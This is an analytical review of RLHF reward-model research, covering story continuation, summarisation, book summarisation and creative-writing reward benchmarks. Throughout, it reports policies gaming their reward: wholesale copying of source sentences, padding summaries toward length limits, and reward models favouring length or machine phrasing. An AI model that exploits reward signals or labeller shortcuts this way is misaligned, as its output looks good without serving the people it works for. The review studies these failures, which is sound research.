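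The descriptiveness samples have the physical details that the instructions asked for, but this sometimes weakens the story. In one excerpt, a character called Ailia looks behind her for pursuers. The untuned model wrote that there was no sign of anyone. The trained policy wrote "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight", although the excerpt has no character by that name.

### Why offline labels were enough

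In the online runs, labellers judged continuations from the policy as it changed. The researchers front-loaded the labelling, so that three-quarters of the labels due after the start arrived by halfway through policy training. This had no visible benefit for continuations, although it seemed to matter for summaries.

One likely reason is that the policy changed only modestly. It drifted 10 nats over 24 tokens, or about 0.4 nats per token, so it made a typical token about 1.5 times as probable as before. The starting model also sometimes wrote cheerful sentences, so the offline labels already included examples of the kind of text the finished policy would write.

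### Why people seemed to need fewer labels than the classifier

It looks odd that 5,000 human choices were enough when the simulation needed 20,000 or more, because noisier labels should increase the number required. The simulated labeller was perfectly consistent, whereas two human labellers picked the same best continuation only 38% of the time on the sentiment task.

In the simulation, success meant coming close to the reward that direct training achieved, whereas in the human experiments it meant beating the untuned model. A policy can easily beat that model while missing some of the available reward. For example, if the best achievable policy scores 3 points above the untuned model, it wins 95% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. A policy with only 90% of that gain wins 94%, so the loss barely changes the win rate.

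A direct match between the two policies would be more sensitive, since the better one would win 57% of the time. In the comparison with 20,000 labels, the extra 15,000 produced no advantage of that size, so the human results do seem to level off early. They may still level off below the best possible result, which is unknown because no one could train a policy directly on human judgement.

The human experiments also used a larger model than the simulation, with about six times as many parameters. The larger model may have needed fewer examples to pick out cheerful text. Nobody ran the simulation with the larger model or the human task with the smaller one, so how much model size contributed is unknown.

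Ziegler and colleagues suggest a further reason, based on a 2017 finding by Radford and colleagues that models trained only to predict text can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. If GPT-2 already represented sentiment internally, the reward model only had to learn from the labels which existing features to use. This explanation is plausible, but the 2019 experiments did not test it. Researchers could test it by training the same reward model from random weights, or by measuring how well a simple classifier can read sentiment from GPT-2's internal representations before any training on human labels. The success with vivid description suggests that the explanation would have to cover more than sentiment.

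### The run with the reversed sign

The programming mistake that filled one run with sexually explicit text amounts to an accidental test of the sentiment reward model. Because the bug reversed both the reward and the KL penalty, the penalty apparently ended up with its usual sign. PPO then maximised −r − β log(π/ρ), for which the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) · exp(−r(x, y) / β)

The run produced a version of the starting model reweighted towards the continuations that the reward model scored lowest. Its output therefore showed that, among plausible continuations, the reward model ranked explicit passages last, rather than sad or violent ones.

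The softmax loss helps to explain this order. Labellers sometimes chose a gloomy continuation because the other three were gloomier, and training then raised its score. But labellers were instructed never to choose explicit text, so training lowered its score each time it appeared beside an acceptable option. Romance novels make up about a quarter of the files in BookCorpus, so the starting model probably wrote explicit passages often enough for the reward model to learn the rule.

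One line of the instructions had therefore determined what the reward model scored lowest. The win rates could not have shown this, because they depend only on the continuations that a correctly trained policy writes. However, the evidence comes from one accident and includes no measurements of how consistently the reward model applied the rule.

Ziegler and colleagues also suggested giving labellers a way to halt a training run, like the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the assembly line.

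### Rebuilding the 2019 system

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes an attempt to reproduce the continuation experiments in newer software. Part of OpenAI's data had been corrupted or lost, so the team substituted similar data. They ran both the original code and their own, and got nearly identical learning curves for sentiment and descriptiveness. This confirms that others can rebuild the training procedure, but checking the 88% and 86% win rates would still require new human judgements of the policies' continuations.

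The rebuild also shows that a lot can depend on details that papers leave out. Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, divides each update by a running measure of gradient size plus a small constant. OpenAI used TensorFlow and Hugging Face used PyTorch, and the two libraries apply this constant differently. With Adam's default settings, PyTorch's effective constant is about a thirtieth of TensorFlow's at the first step, so early updates can be much larger in PyTorch.

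After two passes of policy updates, the estimated KL divergence between the new and old policies was 0.0024 with PyTorch's version of the optimiser and 0.0004 with TensorFlow's. PPO's clipping also took effect 4.4 times as often with PyTorch's. The difference mattered little for the smallest GPT-2, but with the largest one, KL divergence from the starting model reached 17.5 nats in one run with a target of 6. An optimiser written to follow TensorFlow's formula brought the early measurements in line with the original.

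This makes it more plausible that the 2019 descriptiveness policy trained on 2,500 labels failed because of chance or a minor setting rather than a shortage of labels. It also means that comparing label counts requires several runs per count. The team did not try to reproduce the summarisation results, because that training was slow and unreliable.

### Taste in longer prose

Readers can judge whether writing is cheerful or vivid from a single sentence, but judging a whole story also involves plot, originality and pacing. Recent projects have trained reward models on judgements of whole stories, using very different kinds and numbers of labels.

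Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, used votes from a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to shared prompts. Of two stories for the same prompt, the one with more upvotes counts as preferred. They required at least 10 upvotes per story and a clear difference within each pair. The more popular story also had to be posted later, so that it had not won by being visible for longer. The preferred story was the longer one in 65% of the remaining pairs, and they removed pairs until length favoured neither side.

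This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. Stories in the test set averaged about 550 words. The best Bradley-Terry reward model, with 8 billion parameters, matched the votes on 78% of test pairs. The best general-purpose language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73% without training on the votes.

More data of lower quality did not help. A 1-billion-parameter reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65%. Training it on 1.03 million pairs that followed the timing rule but were not balanced for length raised this to 70%, but the model then usually preferred the longer story. In both cases, the model had learned a feature of the voting data other than story quality.

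The trained reward model did less well on new stories. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 crowd workers to compare the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest. The workers chose the high-scoring story 57% of the time and the low-scoring one 41% of the time. This is a small lead, since the best and worst of 64 stories should be relatively easy to tell apart. The crowd workers may have different preferences from Reddit voters, or the models' stories may have been too similar.

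Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, make the best case for using few labels. They trained reward models on only 1,000 pairs, each with a model-written paragraph of 150 to 400 words and an expert's edited version, with quality scores for both. Their best reward model was 74% accurate on a benchmark of 4,729 writing judgements, on which most general-purpose models barely beat guessing. Nine experienced writers agreed with its choices among revised drafts 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when its scores for the drafts differed by more than a point.

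An expert edit contains much more information than a choice between two unrelated texts. The original and edited versions share a lot of wording, so the reward model can learn from exactly what the expert changed. Editing also takes far more work than choosing between two texts. The worse paragraph in every training pair was an unedited machine draft, so the reward model may succeed partly by recognising typical machine phrasing.

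That skill did not carry over to whole stories. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model can pick the preferred story out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The paragraph-trained reward model scored 24.0%, and several general-purpose reward models scored lower, down to 14.9%. Xia and colleagues also found that existing reward models tend to favour machine-written stories over human ones.

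Their own reward model reached 75.0% after training on about 100,000 pairs, most of them built automatically. About 6,000 pairs compared human stories by readership. In roughly 30,000 others, a language model had deliberately spoiled part of a human story, such as its ending. About 10,000 more adapted the continuation task by having two language models continue the same opening. Only one model could see the human author's continuation, and its version counted as better. A language model chose the better text in the remaining pairs, which made up more than half of the total. The researchers avoided comparing human text directly with machine text because the differences were so obvious that the reward model learned them quickly and then performed poorly.

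The starting network made a large difference. With the same training pairs, a reward model based on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0% and one based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.4%. Before this training, Qwen3-8B had scored 53.5% and Llama-3.1-8B had scored 24.3% when asked to judge the stories. These results fit, but do not prove, the 2019 suggestion that labels mainly draw out what a network already represents. Language models produced most of the test's initial rankings, which people then checked, so a reward model trained on similar machine judgements may have an advantage.

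These results do not show how many labels a reward model needs to learn taste in stories. The projects differ in text length, source of labels and starting network, so the paragraph-trained model may have failed because of text length rather than because it had only 1,000 pairs. But no reward model in these projects learned taste in stories as easily as one learned to recognise a cheerful sentence from 5,000 quick choices.

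Training on general preferences does not seem to be a reliable substitute either. For *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts in genres from poetry to advertising, after filtering out texts with serious grammatical or factual errors. Expert annotators graded each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality. Four existing reward models that return a single score agreed with the experts on only 52.7% of pairs on average. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs and reports that their median length is about 2,179 tokens, roughly 90 times the length of a 2019 continuation.

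Ying and colleagues contrast this with 81.8% for generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before naming the better text. That figure is the best result of one model in English. Across three such models and both languages, the average is about 65%. The benchmark has other weaknesses too:

- The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the researchers describe the pairs as matched for length.
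- Two different single-score models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error.
- Nearly all the accuracies for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so that genre probably has only about 11 pairs, and a model's 18.2% there means little.

The benefit of written reasoning is also uncertain. In Fein and colleagues' experiments, a generative reward model that only named the winner did about as well as the Bradley-Terry model, but training it to write its reasoning first lowered accuracy to 72%. Generative models that read both stories together can also favour whichever story is in a particular position, so it is useful to test each pair in both orders. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains generative reward models with human critiques, does this with the LitBench pairs.

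Training a policy with a reward model is harder than using the reward model to pick the better of two finished stories, because training pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model overvalues. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trained a story-writing policy with a generative reward model, which had itself been trained on human labels and synthetic pairs. The researchers sorted the human-labelled examples by how well a stronger model could already judge them. They used the stronger model's written reasoning as training text for the examples it judged reliably. The human labels guided a second stage of reinforcement learning on examples where its verdicts were inconsistent or depended on the order of the stories.

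## Summarisation experiments of 2019: few ratings, many choices, and copying

A short continuation can please a labeller just by mentioning a smile, but summarisation is harder because a summary has to pick out the right facts and state them correctly. In 2019 two teams trained reward models for summarisation. Böhm and colleagues used a small set of existing ratings, while Ziegler and colleagues collected up to 60,000 best-of-four choices per policy. Human judges liked both teams' summaries, but the policy trained on 60,000 choices mostly copied sentences from its source.

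### ROUGE as a guide to single summaries

The crowd workers' ratings came from a dataset that Chaganty and colleagues released in 2018. It covers 500 articles, each with a reference summary and one summary from each of four summarisation systems. Each summary has five ratings, so the dataset contains 2,500 summaries and 12,500 ratings. The conclusion of the paper by Böhm and colleagues mentions "2,500 human ratings on 500 summaries", but both numbers are five times too small.

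ROUGE ranks whole systems fairly reliably when averaged over many articles, but reinforcement learning needs a score that can tell a good summary from a mediocre one of the same article. Böhm and colleagues counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5, on the scale from −1 to 1, and it ranked in the top two of the five. Only 39% of the summaries that scored as good on ROUGE-1, the version that counts single words, met this standard. None of the 12 automatic metrics they tested did better than 44%. A policy that maximises such a metric will often be rewarded for mediocre summaries.

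### A small network on frozen BERT

Their best reward model uses BERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers. BERT encodes the article and the summary separately, and a small network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units turns the two encodings into a score. The researchers trained only this small network, because they had little data and fine-tuning BERT on long articles would have taken a lot of computing. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so they passed longer articles through it in overlapping windows.

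They also tried a design that builds in more assumptions about what makes a good summary. It rewards a summary for sentences that resemble the article's and penalises it for sentences that resemble each other. The table gives results for the best version of each design on articles left out of training.

| Score | Needs a reference summary | Rank correlation with human ratings | Share of its "good" picks that were good |
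|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Yes | 0.290 | 39% |
| ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs | Yes | 0.259 | 41% |
| Similarity of BERT encodings to the reference | Yes | 0.312 | 44% |
| Learned, similarity minus repetition | No | 0.396 | 50% |
| Learned, small network on BERT | No | 0.505 | 56% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from BERT, since the same kind of small network reached only 0.318 and 0.354 with two simpler ways of encoding the text. This fits the earlier suggestion that labels mainly draw out what a network already represents. Even so, the best reward model was wrong about 44% of the summaries it picked out as good.

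### How the summarisers fared with human judges

Böhm and colleagues used this reward model to train two summarisers. One is extractive and trains a new policy for every article it summarises. It picks sentences one by one and receives a reward only when the summary is complete. They added a bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that the summariser picked. They chose this value after reading summaries produced with bonuses from 0.1 to 0.9.

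Five people rated summaries of 30 articles on a scale of 1 to 3. The new summariser averaged 2.52, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two earlier systems trained with ROUGE as the reward. The lowest-rated system had the highest ROUGE scores. Its summaries were longer, which tends to raise ROUGE, and four of the 30 contained redundant sentences.

How much the reward model contributed to this success is hard to tell, because the three systems also use different training algorithms and the bonus steers the new one towards lead-3, which is already a strong summary for news. Böhm and colleagues give no human ratings for the same summariser trained with ROUGE as its reward, or trained without the bonus.

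Their abstractive experiment is a cleaner test. They took an existing system in which one network selects sentences and another rewrites them, and changed only the selecting network's reward. The reward for each new sentence was the amount by which it raised the learned score. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles, and the average rating rose from 1.75 with the ROUGE reward to 2.20 with the learned reward. The system trained with the learned reward was rated higher on 15 articles and lower on three. Six of the 20 summaries had redundant sentences with the ROUGE reward, compared with two with the learned reward.

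Rewriting still introduced errors. One article reported that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had been almost two hours late for a workout and that his opponent, Manny Pacquiao, had promised to be on time. The summary wrongly attributed the promise to Mayweather.

Böhm and colleagues contrast their 2,500 rated summaries with the 287,000 article-reference pairs that supervised systems need. The contrast is a little too favourable to their method, because the rewriting network had also learned from reference summaries, and the researchers used the reference's length to decide when to stop adding sentences. But the rated summaries yielded a better reward than ROUGE, at least on the 50 articles that people judged.

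### Sixty thousand choices

Ziegler and colleagues trained separate policies to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. These policies started from GPT-2 and were not trained on reference summaries, so apart from the "TL;DR:" prompt, their only guidance on what makes a good summary came from labellers' choices. The researchers trained policies online with 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels, and offline with 60,000. They also trained a combined policy, first with supervised learning on reference summaries and then with reinforcement learning using 60,000 labels.

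The researchers compared policies by majority vote, as they did for continuations. The table gives the share of texts won by the online policy trained on 60,000 labels.

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| Combined policy | 80% | 74% |
| Reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Online policy, 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
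| Online policy, 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |
| Offline policy, 60,000 labels | 64% | 65% |

ROUGE gives a very different order. It puts the combined policy first among the trained models on both datasets. It also puts even the supervised baseline above the policy in the table, although labellers almost never preferred the baseline to that policy on Reddit posts.

More labels did not consistently produce better policies. On Reddit posts, the policy trained using 30,000 labels beat the one using 60,000, and the one using 15,000 was far behind. On news articles, the policy using 15,000 labels did slightly better than the one using 60,000, and the one using 30,000 came last.

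These gaps are too large to come from the random choice of 1,024 test texts, so the policies themselves must have differed. On news articles, average ROUGE scores put the three policies in the same order as the labellers did: 29.6 for 15,000 labels, 28.7 for 60,000 and 27.0 for 30,000. But the number of labels need not be the cause. Ziegler and colleagues warn that training runs vary considerably and that repeating them with human labellers is expensive. If two runs with the same number of labels can differ this much, a single run for each number is weak evidence of how many labels a summariser needs.

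The paper nevertheless claims significant returns to more data on both datasets, up to 60,000 labels. As the number of labels increases, ROUGE rises on Reddit posts, from 10.1 to 11.0 and then 11.2, but on news articles it falls and then partly recovers.

### Online against offline labels

The introduction to the 2019 paper gives the online policy a 71% win rate over the offline one on Reddit posts, but the paper's table of human evaluations gives 64%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and this section uses the table's figure. Majority voting raises this win rate too, from about 60% of individual choices to 64%.

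The online policy's advantage was about the same on news articles. In an informal check, the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. On ROUGE, the online policy led by about 3 points on news articles but by only 0.1 on Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues concede that the 3-point gap could be largely noise. The differences in win rate could be too, because policies that differed only in their number of online labels showed gaps just as large. Online labels probably helped, since the online policy did better on both datasets, but one run of each kind isn't enough to determine by how much.

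Online labels may matter more for summarisation than for story continuation because the starting model copied few whole sentences, so offline labels contain few choices between two copied summaries. Once the policy copies most of what it writes, the reward model has to judge which copied sentences make the better summary, and only online labels provide many examples of that choice.

### What the policy copied

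The table gives the share of summary sentences copied whole from the source, calculated from OpenAI's published share of sentences that do not appear there. It also gives the number of summaries, out of 30 for each dataset, in which the researchers found only statements that the source supports.

| Summaries from | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
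|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 | 6 |
| Supervised baseline | 3% | 16% | 8 | 19 |
| Combined policy | 6% | 30% | 11 | 20 |
| Online policy, 60,000 labels | 71% | 98% | 26 | 29 |
| Human authors (references) | 1% | 3% | not checked | not checked |

The models that rephrased the source often swapped names or merged separate sentences into a false one, whereas a sentence copied unchanged usually stays true.

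The policy copied selectively. On news articles, 78% of its summaries began with the article's first three words, but this fell to 1.4% when the article opened with a label and a colon, such as "Winner:". On Reddit posts, the figure fell from 28% to 0.2% when the post opened with a greeting or a filler word such as "so". Ziegler and colleagues therefore call their policies "smart copiers". They also note that the starting model skipped such openings too, so the reward model may have taught the policy only to copy.

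A summary made of true sentences can still mislead, as two of the random Reddit samples show. In one post, the writer enjoys the early seasons of a TV series but complains at length that the last season ruined it. The policy copied the praise, ending with "campy, violent, overly-gory fun", and left out the complaint. In another post, the writer explains a dispute over vote counts with a made-up case, introduced by "E.g.", in which a machine records 120 votes but officials report 100. The policy copied the case without the "E.g.", so the summary reads like a report of real events.

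Reinforcement learning increased copying whether it started from GPT-2 or the supervised baseline, but the increase was much larger from GPT-2. Before reinforcement learning, both models copied about equally few sentences from Reddit posts. Afterwards, the policy that started from GPT-2 copied 71% of its sentences, while the combined policy, which started from the supervised baseline, copied 6%. The researchers don't explain the difference. One possibility is that the supervised baseline, having learned from reference summaries, gave very low probability to a summary copied from beginning to end. The KL penalty for writing one would then have been large.

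### Accuracy or a shortcut

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but not copied ones. The starting model sometimes copied, and those summaries were accurate, while most of its others were not. Labellers chose the accurate ones, so training made copying more common.

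The other explanation is that labellers used copying as a shortcut. Checking that a sentence appears in the source takes much less time than judging whether a paraphrase is faithful and covers the main point. OpenAI describes the rule labellers could have followed as "if the summary copies, then select it".

A rough calculation shows how far accuracy alone can go. Suppose labellers cared only about accuracy, never missed an error, and chose at random when both summaries were accurate or both were inaccurate. If a share a of the policy's summaries and a share b of its opponent's are accurate, the policy's expected win rate is

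a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2

The researchers did not count accurate reference summaries, so the last row of the table assumes that all of them are accurate.

| Opponent | Reddit, expected | Reddit, measured | News, expected | News, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, GPT-2 | 83% | 96% | 88% | 91% |
| Supervised baseline | 80% | 97% | 67% | 80% |
| Combined policy | 75% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
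| Reference summaries | 43% | 96% | 48% | 84% |

Accuracy accounts for much of the policy's lead over the other models, though 30 summaries per model give only a loose estimate. It doesn't account for the policy's wins over the reference summaries. For accuracy alone to produce the 84% win rate on news articles, only about 29% of the references could have been accurate. On Reddit posts, accuracy alone would produce an expected win rate of at most 93%, even if every reference were wrong. OpenAI reports that the researchers read the references and found them accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

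Labellers might have had other honest reasons to reject a reference. One Reddit user wrote a long, thoughtful post about a singer and summed it up as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeller who wants a summary that makes sense on its own could prefer a few sentences copied from the post.

The losses to lead-3 don't settle the matter either. Lead-3 copies everything, but the policy also copied 98% of its sentences on news articles and still lost to lead-3 60% of the time, so labellers must have responded to something besides the amount of copying. Perhaps they noticed that news articles open with the main facts. A labeller in a hurry would also recognise the first three sentences fastest.

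### What better-trained labellers made of lead-3

In 2020, the more closely trained labellers used by Stiennon and colleagues also preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries of news articles. They gave lead-3 an average of 6.23 out of 7 for overall quality, and the reference summaries 5.54.

Length explains part of the difference. Lead-3 summaries averaged 475 characters and references 314, and longer summaries tend to cover more of the article. The researchers used a linear regression to estimate how lead-3 would score if its summaries were as short as the references, and got 5.68, still slightly above the references' score.

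The rest comes largely from the 20 cases already described, in which lead-3 scored at least 3 points higher than the reference and most references left out a key point or added facts. The reference scored higher by that much in only seven cases. Without those 20 cases, the gap of 0.69 points would shrink by about 0.5. The 2019 labellers' preference for lead-3 was therefore partly reasonable for news.

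That defence doesn't work for Reddit posts. Labellers in 2019 preferred lead-3 to the references on 97% of posts, but simple extractive summaries did poorly with the trained labellers of 2020. The comparison is imperfect because Stiennon and colleagues had removed very short references and posts that a general reader couldn't follow. Still, the reversal is large, and it fits the earlier sign that the 2019 labellers shared a standard for Reddit summaries that differed from the researchers'. The shortcut explanation is therefore more convincing for Reddit posts than for news articles.

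The 2020 policies also show that training on human choices need not lead to wholesale copying. Stiennon and colleagues measured how much of each summary's sequence of word pairs also occurs, in the same order, in the Reddit post. During reinforcement learning, this overlap fell from 48.9% to 46.0% for the model with 6.7 billion parameters and rose from 49.0% to 53.3% for the model with 1.3 billion. Better labelling may be part of the reason copying was limited, but these policies also started from a supervised baseline, and the combined policy of 2019 had copied little from Reddit posts even with the older labels.

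A direct test would offer labellers a choice between an accurate paraphrase of a post's main point and a copied sentence about something minor. Labellers who chose the copied sentence would be using the shortcut, because accuracy could not explain their choice. Neither team reports such a test.

### From online labels to batches

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that label quality had limited their results most, and that collecting labels online had made the problem worse. The system had to keep at least 1,000 questions waiting for labellers, and answers typically came back within about half an hour. That left little time to check them, and the researchers did not notice that labellers favoured copied text.

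Online collection also slowed the research. Labelling, reward model training and policy training all ran together, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run. To debug, the researchers often had to switch to an offline run, fix the problem there and switch back.

They planned to collect labels in batches instead, keeping the reward model frozen during each policy training run. Between runs, they would refit it from scratch on all the labels collected so far. This takes little compute because human labels are too expensive to collect in large numbers.

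With batched collection, labellers still see what the trained policy writes, which is the main advantage of online collection. Batches also let researchers choose which outputs to label, such as those the reward model is least certain about. The 2019 experiments did not test batched collection, but Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2016 dialogue study by Li and colleagues in which online and batched training worked about equally well in simulation.

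A batch of labels can take days instead of minutes, so researchers can read a sample of the choices before training a reward model on them. If they had done this with the 2019 summaries, they might have noticed that labellers were not choosing good paraphrases before the policy learned to stop writing them.

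## Summarisation with batched labels, and how accuracy grows with data and model size

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, whose team included six of the 2019 researchers, carried out the plan to collect labels in batches. This produced a published dataset of 64,832 comparisons and policies whose summaries labellers usually preferred to those written by Reddit users.

### Where the pairs came from

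The project produced four generations of reward model, each trained on all the labels collected by then. Labellers compared summaries from the models available at the time, so the summaries changed as the policies did. In the table, an "optimised" summary is one produced using a reward model, through either best-of-N sampling or PPO.

| Generation | New labels | Labels so far | New pairs with an optimised summary | New pairs with a summary from a PPO policy |
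|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 31,124 | 41,914 | 13% | 0% |
| Third | 5,231 | 47,145 | 92% | 50% |
| Fourth | 17,564 | 64,709 | 86% | 69% |

The published breakdown behind these figures adds up to 123 fewer labels than the stated total.

In the first batch, half the pairs compared a summary from a small supervised model with the Reddit user's own, and the other half compared two of the model's summaries. The third batch was the first to include summaries from a PPO policy, which had been trained with a strong KL penalty and had diverged only 1.8 nats from its starting model. The fourth batch included three policies that had diverged further, by 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. In nearly half of that batch's pairs, both summaries came from the same policy, either the 9.4-nat or the 19.0-nat one. Labellers agree least on such pairs, but these are the comparisons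 a reward model has to make during policy training.

The final policies drifted 18.0 nats (1.3 billion parameters) and 14.0 nats (6.7 billion), so by this measure neither went further than policies whose summaries labellers had already judged. Coverage was still uneven, because all the PPO summaries in the dataset came from 1.3-billion-parameter policies. The reward model used to train the larger final policy had therefore not been trained on summaries from a PPO policy of that size. Also, 63% of all the labels are for pairs that contain no optimised summary.

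The researchers had no systematic plan for choosing which models to sample from, and they improved the training settings and cleaned the data between generations. A better fourth reward model is therefore weak evidence that fresh pairs help. Isolating their effect would require training another reward model on the same number of labels for pairs from the early models.

### What the policies achieved

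Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summary to the reference summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summary was preferred about 70% of the time. The policies' win rates are lower than the 2019 policy's 96% against Reddit references, but they are more convincing because the 2020 labellers agreed with the researchers about what makes a good summary.

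In separate ratings, 45% of the larger policy's summaries received a perfect 7 for overall quality, compared with 20% for the supervised baseline of the same size and 23% for the references. The policy scored highest on every dimension that labellers rated, and its lead was largest on coverage.

Part of this lead came from length. The policies learned to write summaries near the 48-token limit. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons, using the identity of the two policies and the logarithm of the ratio of their summaries' lengths. One can write the model as

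log odds that i beats j = aᵢ − aⱼ + c · log(lengthᵢ / lengthⱼ)

If the two lengths are equal, the last term is zero, so the difference between aᵢ and aⱼ gives the length-controlled preference. Correcting for length lowered the larger policy's win rate against the references to about 65%. At that model size, length explained about a third of the gap between the policy and the supervised baseline.

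It is debatable whether all of that third should count against the policy. Using the extra ten tokens to mention the writer's main worry improves a summary, but the regression does not distinguish this from padding.

### From Reddit to the news

About two-thirds of the Reddit posts are about relationships, so a policy trained on them might have learned little about summarising other text. The researchers tested this by having the models summarise CNN/Daily Mail articles. All the models in the table have 6.7 billion parameters except T5, a Google model with 11 billion.

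| Summaries from | Average length, characters | Overall quality, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, shown examples in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| Supervised baseline, trained on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| Policy trained with labels on Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised model, trained on news references | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, trained on news references | 316 | 5.92 |

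A model trained to imitate Reddit summaries was slightly worse at summarising news articles than a pretrained model given a few examples. Reinforcement learning with human labels on Reddit summaries then raised its rating by 0.84 points, almost to the level of a model trained on reference summaries of news. What the reward model learned from the Reddit labels, such as rewarding summaries that include the important facts, apparently applied to news articles too.

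Stiennon and colleagues suggest that the policy would have scored even higher with longer summaries. Among its summaries, an extra 100 characters was associated with 0.87 more points of quality. Extending that trend to the length of the references would give a score of about 6.5, higher than T5's. But the policy's summaries had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so this estimate extrapolates to a length more than four standard deviations above their average.

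### The missing control, and a later experiment that supplied it

The comparison with supervised models is uneven because the supervised baselines learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly at the end of their posts, while the reward model learned from thousands of hours of work by trained labellers. If those labellers had spent the same hours writing summaries, a model trained to imitate them might have done as well, but the researchers considered this test too expensive. The 61% and 43% therefore show that careful comparisons are more useful than careless examples, but whether they are more useful than good examples remains untested.

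Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, ran the missing test on passages from books. The same trained labellers wrote example summaries (demonstrations) and compared summaries from models. The researchers trained 6-billion-parameter models on different numbers of demonstrations. For two of these models, they then collected comparisons of the model's summaries, about as many as the demonstrations it was trained on, used them to train a reward model, and ran one round of reinforcement learning.

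A policy trained with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as a model trained with 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, the policy clearly beat a model trained with 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect as demonstrations, so in both tests the policy's data took about two-thirds as long to collect as the other model's.

The advantage of comparisons thus appeared only once the model was already fairly good. A likely reason is that demonstrations teach a model to write like the labellers, and after 10,000 of them it has learned most of what it can by imitation. Comparisons of its own summaries show which of its remaining habits are faults. Every policy in the experiment started from a model trained on demonstrations, so the result supports adding comparisons to demonstrations rather than replacing demonstrations with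 comparisons.

### Summarising whole books

The passages were the first stage of a larger project. Labellers can't compare thousands of summaries of whole novels, because they would have to read each novel first, and Wu and colleagues estimate that this would cost more than 50 times as much per label. They instead cut each book into short sections, had the model summarise each section, joined the summaries and had the model summarise the result. They repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. At each step, labellers compared two summaries of the text the model had been given, which was short enough to read quickly.

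The instructions also addressed the length problem from 2020 by asking labellers to judge how good a summary was for its length, so that they would not favour a summary just for reaching the length limit.

To test the finished system, two labellers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries. The best 175-billion-parameter model received 6 out of 7 for just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 for just over 15%. Its summaries were still much worse than the human ones on average, and they often read like lists of events.

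Early in the project, labellers judged only the opening sections of each book and the first summary that combined them. Models trained on these labels summarised whole books about as well as models that also had labels from the rest of the process. Errors accumulate as the system combines early summaries, and later labels could not easily correct this.

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model's summary wrongly described this as a marriage proposal. A labeller who sees only that passage can't tell that the summary is wrong. The reward model learns from what labellers can check, so more labels of the same kind would not have taught it to penalise this error.

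### Accuracy against labels and parameters

The 2020 project also measured how a reward model's accuracy depends on its size and training data. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven sizes of reward model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size by about 1.8. If D is the number of labels and N the number of parameters, then

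gain in accuracy ≈ 1.1 · log₂(D_new / D_old) + 1.8 · log₂(N_new / N_old)

Doubling the reward model's size raises accuracy about as much as tripling the number of labels. To gain three points from data alone, a developer would need 3/1.1, or about 2.7, doublings, which means about 6.6 times as many labels. Starting from 64,832 comparisons, that is about 430,000, if the trend holds that far. A reward model about 3.2 times as large would give the same gain without new labels.

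Over the ranges tested, the formula gives a gain of about 3.3 points from more data and 11.4 from larger models. It also fits results from elsewhere in the project reasonably well. It predicts that going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters adds 4.3 points. On three sets of pairs from different models, the larger final reward model agreed with labellers more often than the smaller one, by 5.0, 2.2 and 4.9 points.

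The trend can't continue indefinitely, because the held-out labels contain mistakes. By the earlier estimate of labellers' accuracy, even a perfect reward model would match only about 83% of their choices. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was already close to the accuracy of a single person, but that is below this limit, since labellers match each other only about 72% of the time.

Accuracy also depends on which pairs are tested. The same reward model matched labellers on 69.7% of pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised baseline but on only 62.3% of pairs from the finished policy. A developer who tests only on pairs from early in training will overestimate how well the reward model can guide the policy later.

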